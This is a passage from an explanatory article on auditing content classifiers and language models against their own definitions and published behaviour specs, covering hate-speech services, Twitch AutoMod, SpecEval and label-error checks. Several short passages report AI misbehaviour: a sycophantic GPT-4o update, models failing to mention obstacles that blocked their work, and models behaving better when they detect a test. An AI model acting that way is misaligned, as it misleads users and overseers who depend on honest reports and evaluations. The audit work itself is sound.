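| Microsoft | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 20.4 / 28.1 |
| OpenAI | 5.6 / 33.2 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 17.1 / 25.6 |
| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 3.3 / 20.9 |

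OpenAI's published false negative rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the sentences were hateful, so the published false negative and false positive rates would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. If the accuracy and the false positive rate are correct, the false negative rate is about 54%.

The choice of dataset affects the services' ranking as well as their scores. Perspective was the second most accurate on Civil Comments, at 87.8%, and the least accurate on SBIC, at 60.1%. Jigsaw had reported AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The auditors got 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw also published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets.

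Some of the errors come from the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but an accuracy of only 61.6%, because it flagged very few texts. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful sentences but also raised some more false alarms. Websites that buy these services choose their own thresholds, so their error rates may differ from those in the table.

The paper gives few error rates for separate groups. The most extreme are Google's on ToxiGen, where false positive rates for sentences about Jewish and disabled people reached 99%. Google flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of those 400 were hateful, so Google must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

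The auditors mixed each group's sentences with an equal number from the whole dataset and calculated the AUC on the mixture. The table gives the ToxiGen results in percent; random guessing would score 50.

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80 | 75 | 65 | 86 | 85 |
| Black | 68 | 66 | 66 | 87 | 75 |
| Disabled | 80 | 41 | 68 | 93 | 82 |
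| Female | 86 | 76 | 71 | 82 | 90 |
| Jewish | 77 | 49 | 64 | 86 | 81 |
| Latinx | 71 | 73 | 57 | 86 | 72 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 69 | 57 | 49 | 86 | 73 |
| Muslim | 75 | 50 | 61 | 85 | 86 |

These figures also depend on the dataset's labels, and on how many difficult sentences it happens to contain about each group.

### Swapping the name of the group

The second experiment avoids both problems by changing only one word in each sentence. The auditors chose 34 pairs of terms, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian". Swapping these terms produced 25,738 pairs of sentences built from templates, such as "Being gay is great", and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. For each pair of sentences, the auditors subtracted the hate score of the one about the marginalised group from the score of the other. A negative result means the marginalised group's name raised the score.

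Terms for LGBTQIA+ people had a negative average in every sample and for every service. The average for "gay" was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Amazon had the largest gaps for Muslim and Jewish terms, but those gaps disappeared when the rest of the sentence was hateful. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

The result depends on the word chosen for comparison. Averaged over the five services, "Being Black is fun" scored 0.31 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, which looks like a slight advantage for Black people. "Being Female is fun" scored only 0.16, so "Black" and "White" may both raise the score, which comparing only those two would not reveal.

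In the third experiment, the auditors used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. They hid different words in a sentence and measured how the score changed. Group names were among the words that contributed most to false alarms, making up 26 of the top 50 for Google. But to save queries, the auditors analyzed only misclassified sentences, so this experiment can't establish whether group names mattered more in false alarms than in correct decisions. The swaps are better evidence that the services rely on these names.

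The auditors also read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 missed hateful texts. They attributed 27% of Microsoft's false alarms to a neutral mention of a group, but only 6% of Perspective's.

### When the provider uses a different definition

Hartmann and colleagues could not test most of the services against a definition, because Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI gave no detailed account of how their models operationalise hate speech. For each dataset, the auditors selected the service's categories that best matched the labels and used the highest score among those categories.

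This procedure may explain Google's strange results. Google's service has 16 categories, and some are topics rather than offences, including "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance". If the auditors included these categories, a neutral sentence about Judaism would have counted as hateful because it concerned religion, and one about disability because it concerned health.

Other findings fit this explanation. The words that contributed most to Google's false alarms included "mormon", "hindu", "weapon" and "tax". The auditors were also puzzled that replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" made little difference to Google's scores, although the service had done badly on sentences about Muslims. Both words concern religion, so a topic score would be high for either. Google's scores may have been correct for its own categories, in which case the 99% is poor evidence of how it treats hate speech.

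A little algebra shows how much a difference in definitions can matter. As before, let *f* be the system's output, *Y* the dataset's label and *D* the label that the provider's definition requires. With two classes,

|P(f ≠ Y) − P(Y ≠ D)| ≤ P(f ≠ D) ≤ P(f ≠ Y) + P(Y ≠ D).

OpenAI's service disagreed with the Civil Comments labels on 21.4% of texts. If OpenAI's definition and those labels differ on 10% of texts, the service departs from its definition on 11.4% to 31.4% of them. If they differ on 21.4%, the service may be following its definition perfectly. An auditor who has no estimate of how often the labels differ from the definition, *P*(*Y* ≠ *D*), can't rule out that possibility.

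When the auditors read each service's errors, they judged 2% to 13% of the false alarms to be hateful after all and 7% to 12% of the missed texts to be harmless. Most of the errors therefore stood, but the auditors were applying their own definition of hate speech, not the providers'. Another 2% to 9% of the false alarms were abuse of unprotected groups, which a service that detects insults in general would be right to flag.

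Offensive posts that target no protected group can be far more common on a real platform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* used Twitter's own policy and found that such posts were the main source of false alarms from automated detection. On average, they made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores. Flagging them was an error under Twitter's policy but would be correct under a ban on abusive language.

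Annotators may not have used the published definition when they labeled the data. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw's annotators could label a comment as toxic if it met either condition. The annotators could therefore label a rude comment as toxic even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave, so a model that learned the labels perfectly would fail an audit against the published definition.

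### Findings that survive the objection

Some results don't depend on whose definition the auditor uses. "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great" are both harmless under any ordinary definition of hate speech, so a large gap between their scores is a fault in the service. But for hateful templates such as "destroy all women", the right label after swapping in "men" depends on whether the definition covers dominant groups. The auditors reported harmless and hateful sentences separately, and most of the gaps were larger for the harmless ones, so their main finding about identity terms still holds.

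A gap between two scores leads to a wrong decision only when the scores fall on opposite sides of the customer's threshold. If Google's service reacts to the topic of religion, it can pass the test that swaps "Muslim" and "Christian" and still flag both sentences.

Repeating a query at a later date is another kind of matched test. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe how other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models, with a newer version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, although the text was the same. If the definition and threshold also stayed the same, then for each prompt that changed, one of the two versions was wrong. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark.

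Disagreement between two providers is weaker evidence of a mistake, because each may be following its own rules. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same constructed sentences to seven systems: Perspective, two moderation endpoints and four general-purpose language models. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems were more consistent about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than about groups defined by class, education or interests. Many definitions of hate speech don't protect groups defined by education or interests, so some of this inconsistency may come from different definitions rather than mistakes.

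### Services that close or change

Two of the five audited services will soon shut down. Perspective's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Azure Content Moderator will close on March 15, 2027, and Microsoft had already deprecated it in February 2024, a month before the audit began. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, has several levels of severity for categories such as hate and violence, while the old service gave a yes-or-no answer. Because of this difference, the audited error rates can't be carried over to the new service.

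OpenAI's endpoint is still free, but customers reach it through a name that always points to the latest model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues warn that the model behind this name may change, as happened with Perspective. They published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to keep a record of the system. Researchers can compare other systems with these scores, but they won't be able to test new sentences on Perspective once it closes.

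Audits therefore need to be repeated, so the number of queries each one takes matters more. *Lost in Moderation* ran its first two experiments twice, about three months apart, and got consistent results. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) extends repeated monitoring to language models, and *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for auditing their fairness with fewer queries.

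### Testing Twitch against its own guidelines

When a platform has published its rules, an auditor can use them to determine how the classifier should answer. Shukla and colleagues did this in part of their audit of AutoMod, the tool that filters live chat on Twitch.

Researchers first sent Twitch's AutoMod about 107,000 comments from four datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22% of comments labelled hateful. Several language models given Twitch's guidelines in their prompts did better. These results depend on the datasets' labels, as do most of the figures for the five commercial services.

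A second experiment used 110 offensive messages without slurs that AutoMod had allowed. The researchers replaced the group's name in each message with a slur for that group, and AutoMod blocked all 110. Twitch's guidelines prohibit denigrating people based on race and other characteristics, with or without slurs. If the original messages break that rule, AutoMod should have blocked both versions.

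The most direct test used a clause in Twitch's rules that allows certain words when someone uses them "in an empowering way" and the intent is clear. The researchers chose 20 sensitive words or phrases and had GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences with them, such as educational ones. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these sentences at its maximum setting and 89.5% at a weaker setting called "Some Filtering". Because the exemption comes from Twitch's rules, Twitch can't attribute this result to the researchers using a different definition.

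Twitch could argue that streamers choose the strength of the filter, and that those who select the maximum may want to block every sensitive word. The result for "Some Filtering" is harder to explain this way. The exact percentages are uncertain because they are based on only 20 phrases.

The audit also found a part of the system that Twitch had not documented. Some messages never appeared in the chat or in AutoMod's reports of what it had blocked. Most contained particular slurs, so the researchers suspect that a separate list of banned words removes them first. It can be hard to tell from outside which component produced a result.

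### Checking language models against published behaviour documents

Developers of general-purpose language models also publish rules, but for the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec covers subjects from extremist content to the style of refusals. A model can depart from such rules just as a classifier can depart from its task definition. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec.

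Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe *SpecEval* as the first systematic audit of models against these documents. They divided each document into statements and turned every statement into test prompts.

1. A language model called the TestMaker reads a statement, such as "be rationally optimistic", and proposes ten scenarios. One is a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement.
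2. The TestMaker writes prompts for each scenario, and a candidate model answers them.
3. A judge model rates each answer from 1 to 5 for adherence to the statement. The TestMaker uses the ratings to choose the next scenarios, for three rounds in total.
4. The researchers keep 20 prompts per statement and check a small random sample by hand.
5. Each model in the audit answers the final prompts. A judge then decides whether each answer adheres to the statement, with examples of good and bad answers as a guide.

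GPT-4.1 served as TestMaker, candidate and judge while the prompts were being written. The finished set had 2,360 prompts for 118 statements: 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a dialogue agent that Google's DeepMind described in 2022. The researchers tested 16 models from six developers.

The audit's main measure is three-way consistency. A developer's model answers the prompts for that developer's own document and then judges its own answers, and the score is the share it accepts. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, are now several generations old.

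The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI could be due to chance. Twenty prompts about one statement are not independent, like HateCheck's cases from one template. If the correlation within a statement is 0.2, Anthropic's 980 prompts carry about as much information as 204 independent ones, and OpenAI's 920 as much as 192. The margin of error for the difference is then about eight points, which is larger than the observed difference of under six. Google's deficit is too large to explain this way.

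Google's score measures Gemini against rules written for a different system. The Anthropic and Google documents also contained only general statements, so Ahmed and colleagues expanded the wording and added examples of good and bad answers themselves. For instance, some of Anthropic's principles are comparative, such as choosing the least harmful response, and don't give a cut-off for a judge that has to answer yes or no. A model could follow its developer's document and still fail the expanded version.

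The paper's main text describes a sample of prompts spread evenly over the judge's ratings, but the algorithm in the appendix gives priority to prompts on which GPT-4.1 got low ratings. If the researchers followed the algorithm, the prompts target GPT-4.1's weaknesses in particular, which Gardner and colleagues advised against for contrast sets. Either way, the scores don't estimate how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use.

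### What a failed consistency test means

When a model rejects its own answer, the answer may be wrong, the model may have misapplied the statement as a judge, or the statement may be badly written. Ahmed and colleagues attribute one case to the wording of a statement about preventing imminent harm. In the prompt, a user waiting for an ambulance asked for detailed CPR instructions for a friend lying unconscious beside a pool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 all gave them. Every judge marked all three answers as violations, because the statement calls for a disclaimer and generic advice.

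A high consistency score is less informative than a low one. If a model applies the wrong interpretation of a statement, it can write answers that fit that interpretation and then accept them. A judge that accepted every answer would also trivially get a perfect score.

The researchers also tested every model against all three documents, which raises the problem of different definitions again. OpenAI's document asks for refusals of about one sentence, without preaching. Anthropic's models often refused at length and did badly on this statement, but Anthropic never set that rule for them.

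### The judge is a classifier too

A model judge reads a rule and an answer and returns a yes or a no, so it is a kind of policy-conditioned classifier. Its mistakes affect every score it produces. Let *a* be the true share of answers that comply, *s* the share of compliant answers that the judge accepts, and *c* the share of violations that it rejects. The expected score is

*q* = *s*·*a* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*), and so *a* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

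Suppose the judge accepts 80% of a system's answers. If it accepts 95% of compliant answers (*s*) and catches 50% of violations (*c*), the true compliance rate is 67%. If *s* is 85% and *c* is 90%, the true rate is 93%. An auditor therefore has to measure both *s* and *c* to work out the compliance rate from the score.

Ahmed and colleagues tried three judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and both slightly favoured their own answers on their own developer's document. Two judges could differ by more than nine points on the same model and document, which is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the effect of one judge's bias, but not of a mistake they all make, as they may have done with the CPR answers.

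The researchers also asked three paid annotators to judge 60 answers under OpenAI's document. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The model judges agreed with each annotator about as well as the other annotators did, or better, but this is weak evidence that the model judges were reliable because the annotators barely agreed with one another.

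The researchers attribute the low values to most answers being compliant. Kappa can indeed be low in such samples even when raw agreement is high. Two people who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them and still have a kappa of 0. High raw agreement would therefore not have validated the judges either. A better check would include many more violations. A tester could create them by editing good answers to break one clause, much as Rehan planted faults in agents' prompts. The judge should accept the original answer and reject the edited one.

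### Developers' own tests

Developers test their models' behaviour before release and now publish some of the results. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A developer can run tests that no outsider can, but it also writes the rules, trains the model and chooses what to publish. If it misreads one of its own rules, both the training and the test may contain that mistake.

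A developer that tests its own model also writes the rules, trains the model and chooses what to publish. OpenAI blamed the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on the weight it had given to different feedback signals, but did not disclose more about its behaviour tests until much later, as Ahmed and colleagues note. If a developer has misread one of its own rules, the training and the test may contain the same mistake.

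A good score can also be misleading. A model that detects a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. If a developer trains a model on cases like those in the test, the score may rise without any improvement on other cases.

When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained classifiers on part of HateCheck, the classifiers did not improve on the classes of test left out. This matters for outside audits because Ahmed and colleagues have published all their prompts, and a developer could train on similar ones. Auditors can guard against this by generating new prompts for each audit. All of SpecEval cost about $60 in model fees for generating text and $25 for judging it, so new prompts are affordable.

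## Finding the stage at which the mismatch arose

A failed test shows that a classifier departs from its definition, but to repair it, a team also has to know which stage introduced the wrong rule. If the definition is vague, someone has to rewrite it, and relabelling the data first would waste the annotators' time. If the labels are wrong, collecting more posts and labelling them the same way will strengthen the wrong rule. If the training data contain hardly any attacks on disabled people, the team has to find more. If the data are sound but the training run went badly, or the threshold is in the wrong place, the team may need no new data.

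### Searching the training data

DefVerify's third step is a quick search for the cause when a model does badly on an aspect of the definition. Khurana and colleagues search the training set for related words, mostly taken from HateCheck's sentences, and count how many matching posts have each label. If they find no likely cause in the counts, they read the posts to see whether similar ones have different labels.

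The Talat and Hovy models missed most attacks based on gender. The search of their training tweets found few examples for some groups, wrong labels and a possible shortcut. Each could explain the failure, but the search doesn't show which mattered most. Only 0.8% of the tweets mention "trans", and only two of those are labelled sexist. "Black" appears in 64 tweets, 11 of them labelled racist. Some labels are plainly wrong, such as "racist" for "A woman must be obedient". Several tweets labelled sexist also contain phrases like "I'm not sexist" or "Call me sexist". A model could rely on those phrases in this dataset, but they would not help it with a sentence like "I hate women".

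The DGHS models wrongly flagged attacks on white people, and their training data may explain why. Of the training posts that contain "white", 746 are labeled "hate" and 394 are not. Many of these posts express white superiority, so the label "hate" may well be correct for them, but a model could still learn to associate the word "white" with hate.

The other counts make this explanation less certain. In DGHS, 65% of posts with "white" are hateful, a fairly modest difference from 54% for the whole dataset and 46% for posts with "man". In the MHSC corpus, 120 of the 528 posts that mention "men" (23%) are hateful, which is close to the corpus average of 26%, yet the MHSC models missed much of the hate against men. Counting only the posts that attack white people or men and checking how annotators labelled them would be more useful, but that requires reading the posts.

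### From a correlation to a cause

All these counts are correlations. To find out whether the posts about white superiority cause the false alarms, someone would have to remove or outweigh them, retrain the model and repeat the test.

Lourenço, Freire and Shasha (2020) precisely define a cause in this sense in *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines*. They describe each run of a pipeline by its settings, such as the dataset, learning algorithm and library version, and the user decides which results count as failures. A combination of settings is a *hypothetical* root cause if at least one failed run has it and no successful run does. It is a *definitive* root cause if every run with it fails, whichever of the already-tried values the other settings take. A definitive root cause is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is also definitive.

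Their example has seven runs, and a score below 0.6 counts as a failure.

| Run | Dataset | Algorithm | Library version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iris | Logistic regression | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Digits | Decision tree | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Iris | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Digits | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Digits | Gradient boosting | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | Digits | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 0.3 |
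| 7 | Iris | Decision tree | 2.0 | 0.1 |

After three runs, gradient boosting seems to be the cause because only the failed run used it. Run 5 rules it out, since the same algorithm works with the old library. Runs 6 and 7 then fail with other algorithms and the new library, so the cause is version 2.0. However, the table covers only four of the six combinations of dataset and algorithm for that version, so this conclusion is not definitive without the other two runs.

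For a text classifier, the settings would be the wording of the definition, the annotation guidelines, the choice of posts, their labels, the random seed and the threshold. A run might count as a failure if the model flags more than 10% of insults to professions.

Two of DefVerify's experiments are interventions in this sense, because Khurana and colleagues changed the training data and retrained the models. In one, they removed the "offensive" class from three datasets. This raised most scores, but the Founta models still had trouble with slurs, and the HateXplain models with calls for discrimination.

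Removing the class takes away an answer that the test counts as wrong, but it also shrinks the Davidson dataset by 77%, to about 5,600 tweets. In one dataset, apparently Founta, the researchers also raised the share of hateful posts from a tenth to a third. The experiment therefore shows that the make-up of the training data affected the failures, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the third class.

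In the other intervention, they trained fBERT on a smaller version of the dataset and on an unbalanced one to find out why DGHS models did so well.

| Version | Hateful posts | Other posts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,740 | 15,184 | – |
| Small | 7,537 | 6,463 | Slightly lower scores |
| Unbalanced | 1,687 | 15,184 | Clearly worse at finding hate in other datasets |

Size alone therefore explains little of the advantage. The unbalanced version has a different class ratio and far fewer hateful posts than the small one, and either difference could have caused the drop. Training on 1,687 hateful posts and about 1,400 others would separate the two effects. No experiment tested why the models flag attacks on white people, so the explanation from the keyword search remains a hypothesis, and Khurana and colleagues call the search a starting point.

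### Auditing a codebook through a model's errors

When a language model reads the codebook in its prompt, a researcher can change the definition without retraining the model, which makes it much easier to test whether the wording is at fault. Tai and Li (2026) turned this into a five-step audit in *When F1 Is Not Enough*.

1. Screen the categories. The model labels a development sample, and the researcher calculates precision, recall and F1 for each category. A category goes forward if its F1 is clearly the lowest, or if it has the largest gap between precision and recall and the gap is clearly not zero.
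2. Locate the errors. A confusion matrix, which counts every combination of reference label and model output, shows which categories the model mixes up.
3. Attribute the errors. For each major pattern, a reviewer reads five to ten documents alongside the codebook and decides what went wrong.
4. Revise the codebook, one entry at a time, but only where the reviewer found a defect in the text.
5. Run the original and revised codebooks on held-out documents, with the same model and settings.

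The third step has four possible outcomes. If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the model made an error. If the rule clearly supports the model's answer, or if similar documents have different reference labels, the problem is in the labels. If the codebook is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory in a way that a clarification can fix, it has a defect. The fourth outcome, a "substantive issue", is a disagreement that only a new rule for the concept can resolve, and Tai and Li leave that to subject experts. Revising the codebook requires that most of the documents reviewed show the same defect.

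Tai and Li tried the audit on the BFRS codebook for political violence in Pakistan, using Llama-3.3-70B. The category "Other" had the lowest F1, at 0.40. The confusion matrix showed that the model put 30% of the "Other" reports under "Assassination". They then read the entries and found that the definition of an assassination requires deliberate targeting, but under a clarification below it, the label applies whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds" or other marks of violence. A report of an unidentified body by a road therefore fits the clarification but not the definition. The entry for "Other" didn't help, because it was mostly an instruction to use the category when nothing else fits.

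Tai and Li first rewrote the definition of "Other" to state when it applies, for example when the report doesn't establish who was responsible or whether the victim was a target. They then changed the clarification so that a body with bullet wounds counts as an assassination only if the report shows that someone had singled out the victim. They also replaced all category names with codes to check whether the name "Other" was misleading the model. F1 for "Other" fell to 0.24, so the name was helping and they kept it.

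The second codebook, by Tom Hunter, sorts national leaders' statements about European Council summits into four categories: claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. The model used "Descriptive" too often, and 29 of the 70 statements it put there belonged elsewhere. One passage in the codebook listed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while another allowed statements about future actions to count as claiming credit. In the revised codebook, a "must" or "should" statement is descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular.

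The table gives F1 on the held-out documents.

| Codebook | Category | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | Other | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| | Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| | Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| | Average of all 12 | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Credit claiming | Sharing credit | 0.589 | 0.653 |
| | Claiming credit | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| | Shifting blame | 0.682 | 0.711 |
| | Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 |
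| | Average of all 4 | 0.651 | 0.679 |

The gains for "Other", "Riot" and "Sharing credit" are too large to attribute to chance, but the gain for "Assassination" is not. "Riot" improved even though nobody edited its entry, because the model mislabeled fewer riots as "Other". The average for political violence barely changed, partly because recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26, a loss of about five or six reports out of 78.

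Tai and Li also calculate how many held-out documents such a comparison needs. If a revision corrects the classification of *d* documents in a category and introduces no new errors, the improvement is about √*d* standard errors. A conventional test with 80% power requires an improvement of 2.8 standard errors, so *d* must be at least 2.8² ≈ 8. If the error affects 8% of a category's documents, the researcher needs about 100 documents from that category.

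A higher F1 shows that the model reproduces the reference labels better. Tai and Li acknowledge that it doesn't prove the new wording is closer to what the codebook's authors meant, and they recommend having people apply both versions.

### Labels that look inconsistent

The category for government attacks on civilians had also failed the screening, with a recall of 0.46 in the development sample. The model labeled many of these reports as attacks on "non-state combatants", meaning militants. Tai and Li attributed the errors to the reference labels and did not revise the codebook. They list six near-identical reports in which security forces destroy the houses or hideouts of suspected militants. The reference labels class three of them as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on combatants, while the model classed all six as attacks on combatants.

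These labels may follow a rule, though. In all three "combatant" reports, helicopters or jets bomb the hideouts, while in the three "civilian" reports, police or soldiers demolish buildings in what read like ground operations. A seventh report, in which soldiers destroy houses during a search, is also labeled "civilians", which fits the pattern. The coders may have treated bombing as combat and demolition as an attack on property, without writing this down.

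Seven reports are too few to establish that. But Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned Mistral-7B, which could learn from the labels, had a recall of 0.70 on this category in the same sample. That would be hard to achieve if the coders had chosen between the two labels at random. A researcher could check by writing down the suspected rule and testing whether it predicts the labels of other such reports. If it does, the codebook is at fault, and relabelling the reports would erase a distinction the original coders made deliberately.

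Hunter's codebook provides further evidence of unwritten rules. After several rounds of training and refinement, his coders reached 0.78 agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, corrects for chance). Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Different people did the coding in the two cases, so the training may not explain the whole gap. Still, Röttger and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared detailed guidelines with a one-sentence definition. A language model, like the independent coders, has only the published text, so when it disagrees with the reference labels, the cause may be rules that the original coders used but never wrote down.

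A defect can also depend on the model. Tai and Li repeated the audit with Gemma 4 31B, which also had trouble with "Other" and "Assassination". It labelled as "Other" eight of the nine assassinations that Llama had mislabelled that way, and the revised wording raised its F1 for "Other" by about 0.05. With the credit-claiming codebook, however, Gemma's errors led to a different revision, on statements that credit both a leader's own government and the EU for the same outcome. That revision raised Gemma's F1 for "Sharing credit" by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. If a clarification helps one model and harms another, the text is probably not the only cause of the mismatch.

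### Dividing errors between annotators and the model

A team can also read the cases where its classifier disagrees with the reference labels and decide whether the model or the annotators were wrong in each. Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020) did this in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*. Their classifier sorted tweets from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic into hostility towards East Asia, criticism, discussion of prejudice, and neutral tweets. They examined 340 such disagreements from a validation set of 2,000 tweets, and attributed 58 (17%) to the annotators and the rest to the model.

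The 17% is the share of wrong labels among the tweets on which the model and the label disagreed, which were the only ones the researchers reviewed. Wrong labels are much more common there than elsewhere, so 17% overstates the error rate of the whole dataset. The 58 wrong labels make up 2.9% of the validation set, but that is closer to a minimum, because nobody reviewed the 1,660 tweets on which the model and the label agreed. If the model had learned one of the annotators' mistakes, the two would agree on the wrong answer. If 5% of the unreviewed labels were wrong, the total would be 141 tweets, or 7% of the validation set.

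The share of errors due to the annotators also depends on the model. With the same labels, a classifier that made half as many mistakes of its own would have 199 errors, of which the annotators would be responsible for 58, or 29%.

The division also has no category for errors caused by a vague definition. Vidgen and colleagues attribute 46% of all errors to the model in "edge cases", where the tweet was ambiguous and the model's answer had some merit. The largest group involved distinguishing hostility from criticism, which the annotators had also found difficult. Their agreement on the criticism category was only 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa. Under Tai and Li's scheme, many of these errors might count as codebook defects or substantive issues. If so, a larger dataset, which Vidgen and colleagues suggest as one remedy, would contain more of the same disagreement.

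The clearer model errors are more informative. In over a third of them, the model detected hostility or criticism but failed to identify the target, such as India or the World Health Organization. Contrast pairs that differ only in the target would be an obvious remedy.

### Checking the labels themselves

To measure label errors properly, someone has to check labels regardless of what the model predicted. In the largest example, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The collection's creators had never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote some, and seven students spent about two years checking every page against them.

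Larson and Leach judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong. Roughly half of those pages fit none of the categories, and the rest belonged in another category or in several. The rate varied from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. These figures depend on definitions that they wrote after the collection was labelled, partly by looking at how it used each label. For example, they assigned cheques to "budget" because cheques were more common there than under "invoice". They also say that letters and memos are often hard to tell apart, and most of the letters they relabelled became memos. Some of the labels they judged wrong may follow an older rule that nobody recorded.

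Software that detects label errors would have missed many of them. It usually trains a model on the labels and flags those to which the model gives a low probability. This works when mistakes are rare and scattered, but when annotators repeat the same mistake, the model learns it and gives the wrong label a high probability. LayoutLMv3, a model that uses the text and image of a page, predicted the old label on 76% of the test pages whose labels Larson and Leach had changed, and the new label on 16%.

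They also retrained models on the corrected labels, which revealed an effect that correcting only the test labels would have missed. Correcting only the test labels left LayoutLMv3's accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.6% instead of 94.8%. Correcting the training labels too raised it to 97.5% on the same test pages, averaged over three seeds. On about 1,000 pages from other sources, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 97.2%, almost entirely because the model now recognised handwritten pages.

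Few teams can check every label. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied how few checks are enough, using 33,403 records of wild animals in Kenya. Their method needed 603 expert reviews to measure the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that lets the auditor stop at any time. The new method concentrates the reviews on groups of records where the number of errors is most uncertain, and weights the results so that this doesn't bias the estimate.

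An overall error rate isn't enough, because some errors affect the results more than others. Labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species to the records, while confusing two common animals changes little. The biodiversity score was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 after experts corrected them.

The same applies to the clauses of a definition. In the earlier example of a test set with 10,000 posts, annotators who mislabel all 100 insults to professions have an error rate of only 1%. An audit that is accurate to within two percentage points couldn't distinguish that from zero. The team would have to sample insults to professions separately to detect the problem.

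### Changing one stage at a time

If the small social network finds that its classifier flags "all lawyers are parasites", it can test each stage by changing only that stage.

| Stage | What to change | Result that points to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Move the cut-off score | The model already scores insults to women above insults to lawyers |
| Training | Retrain with other seeds | Some runs pass and others fail |
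| Definition and guidelines | Have new annotators label the failed cases from the written rule, before and after a rewrite | They disagree under the old text and agree under the new one |
| Labels | Relabel a sample of insults to professions under the written rule, correct the training labels and retrain | The failures become rarer |
| Choice of posts | Add correctly labelled insults to professions and retrain | The failures become rarer than after adding as many unrelated posts |

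The team checks the threshold and the seeds first because these checks need no new labels. If the model scores the sentence about lawyers 0.8 and the same sentence about women 0.9, a threshold of 0.85 separates them, although the team must check what else the change lets through. If both sentences score 0.9, no threshold can separate them.

If only some seeds pass, the training data are compatible with both the right rule and the wrong one, a problem called underspecification. The team could keep a run that passes, but adding examples of the clause would be safer, since a retrained model may fail again.

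The random seed also affects the other comparisons. Suppose the failure rate has a standard deviation of three percentage points across runs, and the team trains five models before a change and five after it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 points, so an improvement of less than about four points could be chance.

One change at a time can still mislead when two stages are at fault. Imagine these failure rates on insults to professions:

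| | Old labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| No added posts | 60% | 40% |
| Added posts | 45% | 8% |

If anything above 10% counts as a failure, every run with the old labels fails, and so does every run without the added posts. By Lourenço and colleagues' definition, the old labels and the lack of the added posts are both definitive root causes. A team that tried each repair separately would see two disappointing results and might give up on both repairs.

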